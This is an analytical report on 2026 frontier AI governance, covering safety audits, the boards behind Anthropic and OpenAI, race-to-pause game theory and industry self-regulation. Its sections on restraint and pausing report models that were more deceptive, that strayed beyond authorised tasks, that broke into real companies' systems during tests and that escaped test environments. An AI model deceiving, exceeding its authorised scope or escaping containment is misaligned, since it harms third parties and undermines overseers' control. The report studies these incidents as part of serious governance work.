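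Developers that signed commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building mechanisms that can shut down a model under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment goes further than the White House commitments of 2023, but the signatories did not agree on when a company must use the mechanism. They will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They only "acknowledge" the danger of safeguards being removed from open-weight models.

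Companies and governments also agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a common format and to share warnings about serious incidents. Publishing results this way would make it easier for outsiders to compare different developers' tests. The signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this promise has little effect in a country without such standards. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk.

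### What the audits measured

Wang and colleagues carried out the most systematic check on the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. Two team members answered every question for each of the 16 companies. The two agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The team accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

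The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government.

A company that protected its model weights well but disclosed nothing about its security would have scored zero, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can be good security. They also note that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough about their security to earn two of the three available points, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

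Some of the scores are too generous. A company whose models don't produce sound or images could earn all four points for marking AI-generated sound and images without doing anything. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it has partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anybody's behaviour. Every company published its models' capabilities, for example, but companies have to do that anyway to sell their models.

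The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and more recent. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, with a cutoff of 3 June. They used public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert graded against an absolute standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

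| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
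| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including research on how to control it. All three leading companies did much better on sharing information than on existential safety. The remaining domains cover risk assessment, current harms, and governance, which includes a company's legal form (such as public benefit status) and its protection of whistleblowers. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

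The index also largely measures disclosure. The Future of Life Institute admits it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It cannot assess how well a company protects its model weights, and it expects to undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. Chinese companies may lose marks because their regulators do not expect them to publish as much, though the institute gave the experts a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias.

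The institute isn't a neutral party either. It campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the index's 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed that call and whether it answered the index's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that when the index came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The index's expert panel includes the researcher who initiated the 2023 statement on human extinction. A panel less worried about extinction might have given higher grades for existential safety, but it would have had the same difficulty finding a framework from Mistral or DeepSeek. The ranking also broadly agrees with that of Wang and colleagues, who put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta using a different method and evidence from eighteen months earlier.

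### Restraint and failure in 2026

Some of the best evidence of restraint comes from models that companies have declined to release. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic built Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks on these flaws without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release without strict restrictions and withheld it from the public. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, so the government was for a time more cautious than the developer. Anthropic released a later version in November.

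OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI has since written, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

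In both cases a developer gave up revenue after its own tests went badly, which is what safety frameworks are meant to make developers do. But neither company gave up its competitive position. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, only weeks after the planned release date of the model it had shelved. A delay that short costs a company much less than the pause in training that Anthropic once promised, so it is weak evidence that a company would go through with such a pause.

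Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all abandoned earlier bans on military uses. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. A supplier would need to do more to follow the OECD's due diligence guidance, because it cannot track the harm if it does not know how a customer uses its product.

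The clearest failures happened during safety work. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic also faulted the models, concluding that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

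These companies were looking for dangerous abilities before release, as they had promised in 2023. A rule about which models a company may release would not have prevented the incidents, because the harm did not depend on a release. The incidents came to light after the index's cut-off date, so they did not affect Anthropic's top ranking. They might not have lowered its score much anyway, since companies earn credit on the index for reporting serious incidents.

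The same gap exists when a company's staff use a new model before its public release. They may give it access to code, data and other systems before outsiders have finished, or started, testing it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its outside testing relates to this internal use. OpenAI said outsiders finished their tests only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

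## Can a company's legal structure and investors make it put safety first?

An AI developer's directors can rewrite its safety framework, hold back a model or fire the chief executive. Whether the company keeps a safety promise that starts to cost it money depends partly on who chooses those directors, what the law lets them consider and who can put pressure on them. OpenAI and Anthropic both built unusual structures to protect safety from commercial pressure. OpenAI's failed in 2023, and Anthropic's is under new strain because the company went public in November 2026.

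### What the law asks of directors

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, who traditionally have a duty to maximise the value of the shareholders' stock, as Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) explains. Directors still have considerable discretion, because courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. A board that delays a dangerous model can argue that a disaster would ruin the company. It is on weaker legal ground if it admits that it is delaying for the public's sake and that the delay will cost shareholders money even in the long run.

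Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

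The law does not specify how much weight directors must give to safety and to profit. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. A board that had studied the risks could probably meet this test whether it held a model back for a year or released it immediately.

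Only shareholders, not the people a company harms, can enforce the balancing duty. They must own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. Two per cent of Anthropic was worth about $35 billion after its first day of trading, so the listing greatly reduced the shareholding needed to sue. Such suits will probably still be rare, because a shareholder who wants more caution would gain little money by winning and would probably lose to any board that had kept good minutes. The company must also report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the board chooses the measures. Unless the charter or bylaws require it, the company does not have to publish the report or have anyone outside check it.

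A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped the status by May 2024.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic did not think the legal form was enough. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trustees were originally meant to elect more directors over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They now elect four of the seven, a right they have had since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

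Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of share:

| Holder | Class | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| Company owned by the seven co-founders | F | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| Public investors, founders and staff | A | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | N | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
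| Employees other than the founders | E | A few limited matters | No |

If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

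The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. In October 2026 they were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's view in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

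If the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could intervene only by electing and removing directors. They would have to persuade the four directors they elected to stop the release, or replace them with people who would, and this could take longer than the release itself. The trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, but it only has one when all four of its seats are full. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of those seats was vacant on 7 October 2026, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie.

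The founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders support them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over, say, two more months of testing. The need for all seven to agree protects the trust, since any one founder can block its dissolution. But the trustees know about this power and might give in before the founders use it.

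### OpenAI, before and after 2025

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, its largest investor (Fortune, 2026). The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but if the employees had carried out their threat, it would have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff.

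The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can insist on safety. Fortune says the directors acted "reportedly in part" over safety concerns, while a later independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. The directors also told the staff very little, and a board that published evidence of a dangerous model might keep more employees on its side. Still, a developer's value lies largely in its employees, who could also leave within days in a dispute about safety.

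Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. When that board decided in 2021 to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory, several US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. The board stood by its decision, but Unilever sold the Israeli business over its objections, which shows that an owner may be able to get around a board it cannot remove.

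OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general also insisted that the company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

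These terms are stricter than Delaware's balancing duty, which always requires directors to give some weight to shareholders' interests. They also give the committee a direct power to stop a model, which Anthropic's trustees lack. An attorney general can take a charity to court without owning any shares. The weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the new structure took effect, every director of the foundation, including Altman, was also a director of the company, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, so the foundation's directors would mostly be checking their own decisions.

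### What a delay would cost

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the filing described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The company mainly blamed computing power bought at high prices on short contracts, and also cited a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The loss is small relative to revenue and does not suggest a company in distress.

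Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger, at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. The company orders capacity well before it expects to use it, so it has to keep growing quickly to pay its bills.

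Anthropic could still afford a delay. If holding back a model kept revenue flat for two quarters, when it would otherwise have grown by 47 per cent in each, as it did in the third quarter, the company would lose about $28 billion in sales. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Zinner estimates that it kept about $117 billion from its share sales in November. A halt of several years would be harder to afford, because the company would still have bills to pay and customers would have time to settle with a competitor.

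Some of the pressure comes through contracts. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. AMD's promised investment depends on the delivery and deployment of its chips. Google, AMD, Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft bought non-voting shares in November while supplying Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. They can influence the company without votes, although Zinner rightly notes that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them to press the company.

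Anthropic has been fairly open with investors about the dangers. According to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), the first risk in its prospectus is that its models have behaved in misaligned or autonomous ways and may do so again. The company also warned that its safeguards might be inadequate and that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus still plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Companies have a legal motive to list risks in a prospectus, since investors who were warned find it harder to sue, and listing a risk doesn't oblige a company to do anything about it.

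### What a stock-market listing changes

Before Anthropic's IPO, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that benefit-corporation status might lead some investors to value the stock less. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading the next day. Any such effect was too small to keep the price within the company's target range of $70 to $78. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, put the company's value after a day's trading at $1.75 trillion.

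The new shareholders cannot vote out the board. Anthropic told them they would generally be unable to change the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". But they can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay staff in stock. Anthropic must now also publish quarterly results, so investors will soon see what a delayed model has cost. Tallarita expects them to press the company if a safety decision hurts profits.

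Staff gain personally when the share price rises. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and NPR estimates that the company's 5,300 employees together hold $232 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which weakens their financial motive but does not remove it, since a higher price also means more to give. Employees can also push the company towards caution. One Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

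Shareholders who want more caution can propose a resolution, for example asking a company to report on the risks of its AI. Such resolutions are usually only advisory, and founders can defeat them at two of the largest listed developers. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two co-founders together hold a majority at its parent company, Alphabet. The overall result can therefore understate support among other shareholders. If founders with 50.1 per cent of the votes oppose a resolution and it receives 30 per cent overall, about 60 per cent of the other votes supported it.

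OpenAI filed preliminary papers for its own listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it had delayed the plan.

### Whether the structures would hold

The best argument for these structures is that they protect managers who want to be careful. Friedman observed that shareholders can fire an executive who lowers profits, but Anthropic's outside shareholders can't. They also bought their shares after reading a letter in which the founders kept the option to move more slowly for safety, even if that made the company less competitive. An executive at an ordinary company with dispersed shareholders would have less protection.

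Protecting the founders from investors does not stop the founders themselves from putting the public at risk. The trust is supposed to do that, but nobody has yet seen it overrule them. The 2026 record also does not show that legal form alone makes much difference. Anthropic and OpenAI led the Future of Life Institute's index, but Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary company, came close behind.

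Directors who sincerely put the mission first may also decide that the mission requires them to keep up with competitors. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz, however, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, citing its competitors. It had no public shareholders at the time, and the trust already existed.

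## Why does no AI company stop alone, and could they stop together?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of its competitors, and better governance inside the company would not have stopped them. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain why developers may keep racing even if they would all rather stop. It also suggests what would have to change for them to stop together.

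### Two labs deciding whether to pause

Suppose two labs must each choose between pausing and racing without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each result is for the lab making the choice, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

| | The other lab pauses | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab pauses | 3 | 1 |
| This lab races | 4 | 2 |

If one lab pauses, the other gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing, because a lone racer wins the market. If one lab races, the other gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing, because a lone pauser loses its customers and still lives with the danger. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by pausing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied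 the term to the AI industry in July.

Promises do not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that is certain its rival will keep its word still gains by breaking its own. A penalty for racing, such as a fine or a lost contract, can solve it. If the penalty takes more than 1 point off a lab's payoff, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the other lab does.

Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2.5, because the labs now believe the winner might well lose control of what it built. Pausing is then better if the other lab pauses (3 against 2.5), but racing is still better if the other lab races (2 against 1). The choice therefore depends on the probability, p, that the other lab will pause. On average, pausing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Pausing is better when p is more than two-thirds.

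With these payoffs, nobody needs to punish a lab for racing, because a lab that trusts its rival to pause already wants to pause too. The labs mainly need good evidence about each other, such as from inspections. Without it, they can still end up racing. For example, both will race if each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will pause.

Real developers' payoffs depend on how dangerous they think the technology is and who they think can handle it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. A lab that lacked trust in its rivals would reason this way. But a lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals will put a high value on winning, which brings back the prisoner's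 dilemma. Several developers, including Anthropic, were founded by people who thought they would be more careful than the leading company at the time.

The example also assumes that labs choose only once, but real labs can change course every month. This makes a joint pause easier to keep if cheating is discovered quickly, because the other labs can then resume work. Being able to resume helps much less if a few months' head start in automating AI research would decide who wins.

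### What happens when labs can cut corners

Most developers choose how much care to take, rather than simply whether to stop or race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

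The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But each of the n teams already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the reduction only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). If this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

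When µ and enmity (e) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose one-fifth, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five teams still run a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, because a weak team can win only by taking risks. The risk is also 67 per cent if everyone's capability is public, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

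This finding is awkward for anyone who wants developers to publish their test results, since those results show rivals how close they are. However, the model doesn't include a way for a team to show that it has stopped, which a joint pause would need. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, and suggest that teams merge or make agreements to escape the equilibrium.

The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the model's assumptions that one team wins everything, every precaution slows a team down, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026 several companies sell AI models of similar quality, and some customers may prefer the safer one. But safety work would have to attract many customers to reverse the main conclusion, that teams take less care when they have more rivals and dislike them more.

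### How much time a lone halt would buy

If the leading developer stopped, it would delay new capabilities by roughly the time the next developer needed to catch up. Among American companies, that gap is small. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November 2026, so if either had stopped, the other would have continued at about the same level.

A halt by every American company would gain more time. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt, estimated in November 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they expected the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

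Estimates of the lag for late 2026 are similar or shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

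These estimates probably understate how long American developers could halt before somebody overtook them. They compare only released models, and the leading American developers have stronger unreleased ones. Chinese developers also learn partly by distilling American models, so they would probably advance more slowly once they had caught up.

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, or projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. By that rule, the current lead allows a total delay of a few months, which companies can use only once unless they rebuild the lead. That is enough time to repeat a set of tests or repair a security system, but Scher and colleagues think that making superintelligence safe could take decades.

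### What the companies say they would do

Developers sometimes stop alone for a short time. Altman said in July 2026 that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported. In September, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment again, and Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time. OpenAI paused to fix a known fault each time and could expect to resume once it had done so. A company that paused until someone solved the general problem of controlling advanced AI would not know when it could resume.

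Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, set out the company's conditions for a longer halt. Anthropic reported that its Claude models were already doing much of the work of AI development. By May, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In a regular test of how much Claude can speed up the training of a small AI model, its average speedup had risen from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Humans were still better at choosing what to work on, but Anthropic thought that advantage might not last.

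Anthropic conceded that one lab could pause immediately, but thought this would only change which lab was in front. It wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if it could verify this. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

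Even with these conditions, Anthropic only "expects" to pause, which is less than a promise, and nobody can hold it to the offer until a verification system exists. It did say that it would help build one. In the terms of the example, Anthropic is describing the game that needs trust, since it says it would stop if it knew the others had. We can't tell from its statement whether it would still stop if a company could gain a great deal by racing alone.

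Employees took up the same theme on 28 July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later reported 1,324.

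Amodei signed the open letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to a rough count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the first day's signatories included 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent.

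The letter probably drew so many signatures because its request was modest. One OpenAI signatory opposed any stop, while another thought the world might urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the letter but complained that it played down the danger. He wanted it to ask for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with him on the substance but thought that far fewer people would have signed if the letter had used the word "stop".

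On 12 September, the day Amodei's essay came out, Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, joined Musk and Altman in endorsing its general direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, pointed out that the leaders had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. Hassabis said the details needed working through.

### Three complaints about the call to slow down

Many critics replied that the companies could just stop. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they refused, people would know they had been trying to get rules written in their favour or to influence the election.

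The companies argue that if they stopped, a rival would take their place. This is a good argument against a long halt, but a weaker one against smaller steps. A company can move staff and chips from improving its models to making them safe, and Mowshowitz argues that the labs neglect safety so badly that this would be in their own interest. A company could also stop briefly and publicly to show that it means what it says. In a prisoner's dilemma its rivals would take advantage, but if they mainly lack trust, a visible halt might raise their estimate of p above two-thirds. The signatories of the July letter addressed Washington, although OpenAI's staff had shown in 2023 how much pressure they could put on their own company.

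Sacks and others also asked why China would wait. Berkowitz observed that nobody there was having a similar change of heart. Chinese observers have their own reasons for suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock-market listing days before its June statement. Supporters of pacing reply that they would not rely on China's word. Anthropic would pause only if it could verify that developers in other countries had paused too, and the July letter calls for the tools to do this. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, thinks an arrangement could begin with just the United States and China. These arguments show that a joint pause need not be naive, but they give China no motive to join one.

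The remaining complaint is that a slowdown would protect the leading companies. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's warnings would conveniently crush his competitors. President Trump made nearly the opposite point when he asked why the industry's leaders wanted regulation that could bankrupt them.

A joint stop could help or hurt the leading developers, depending on its terms. If every developer had to stop where it was, the leaders would keep their lead and go on selling the best models. If the agreement instead set a ceiling on everyone, competitors could catch up, and the leaders would lose much of what they had paid for. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal, which sets a ceiling, would give up America's technological lead. Presumably China would prefer a ceiling because its developers could catch up, and Anthropic's shareholders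 would not because the company could lose its lead.

### Can an industry police itself?

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators asked the frontier labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the labs would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The legislators explained in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not want the framework to replace laws like the ones they had sponsored in New York, Illinois and California.

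The American chemical industry tried something similar. In the 1980s its reputation collapsed, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, which all its members had to join. The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

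The codes told companies to reduce their pollution but not by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as AI developers do under their safety frameworks. No outsider had to check the results. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one for that reason by the time of King and Lenox's study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

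King and Lenox used the US Environmental Protection Agency's records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, covering 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members.

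King and Lenox found no evidence that membership in the programme made companies improve faster. In their simpler models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that method relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore advise caution about saying that the programme made its members worse. They also measured only routine emissions, so they could have missed progress on accidents or worker safety.

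Pollution from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and it fell faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more for non-members than for members, by drawing attention to companies outside it. Membership could serve as a kind of insurance, because a polluter in the programme looked much like a clean company in it and could point to its membership if something went wrong.

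The American nuclear industry had more success. The operators of its power plants belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects them. Joseph Rees, a political scientist whose work King and Lenox discuss, concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. INPO had few members, and government regulation limited the competition between them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

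King and Lenox infer that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. They compare just two industries, which differ in many ways, so this is only a reasonable hypothesis. AI resembles both in some ways. There are few frontier developers, as there were few nuclear operators, but they compete much harder for customers and staff than companies in either industry did. The US government showed that it could stop a model when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026. But AI developers have no equivalent of INPO to inspect them and report the worst cases. Outsiders also have nothing like the emissions records that were needed to discover that Responsible Care's members were doing no better than other companies.

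### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that would make a halt automatic. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the work that led to it and notifies the others, which pause related work too. They study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds. If the scheme had existed in early 2026, Anthropic's discovery that Mythos could write attacks on most major operating systems might have stopped similar work at OpenAI and Google as well.

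In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent supported the idea behind the scheme, agreeing that labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The whole industry stops when one company fails a test, so a company that reports a danger does not fall behind. But this gives every company a reason to choose easy tests or interpret the results generously. A company that is behind might also welcome an alarm that stops the leader.

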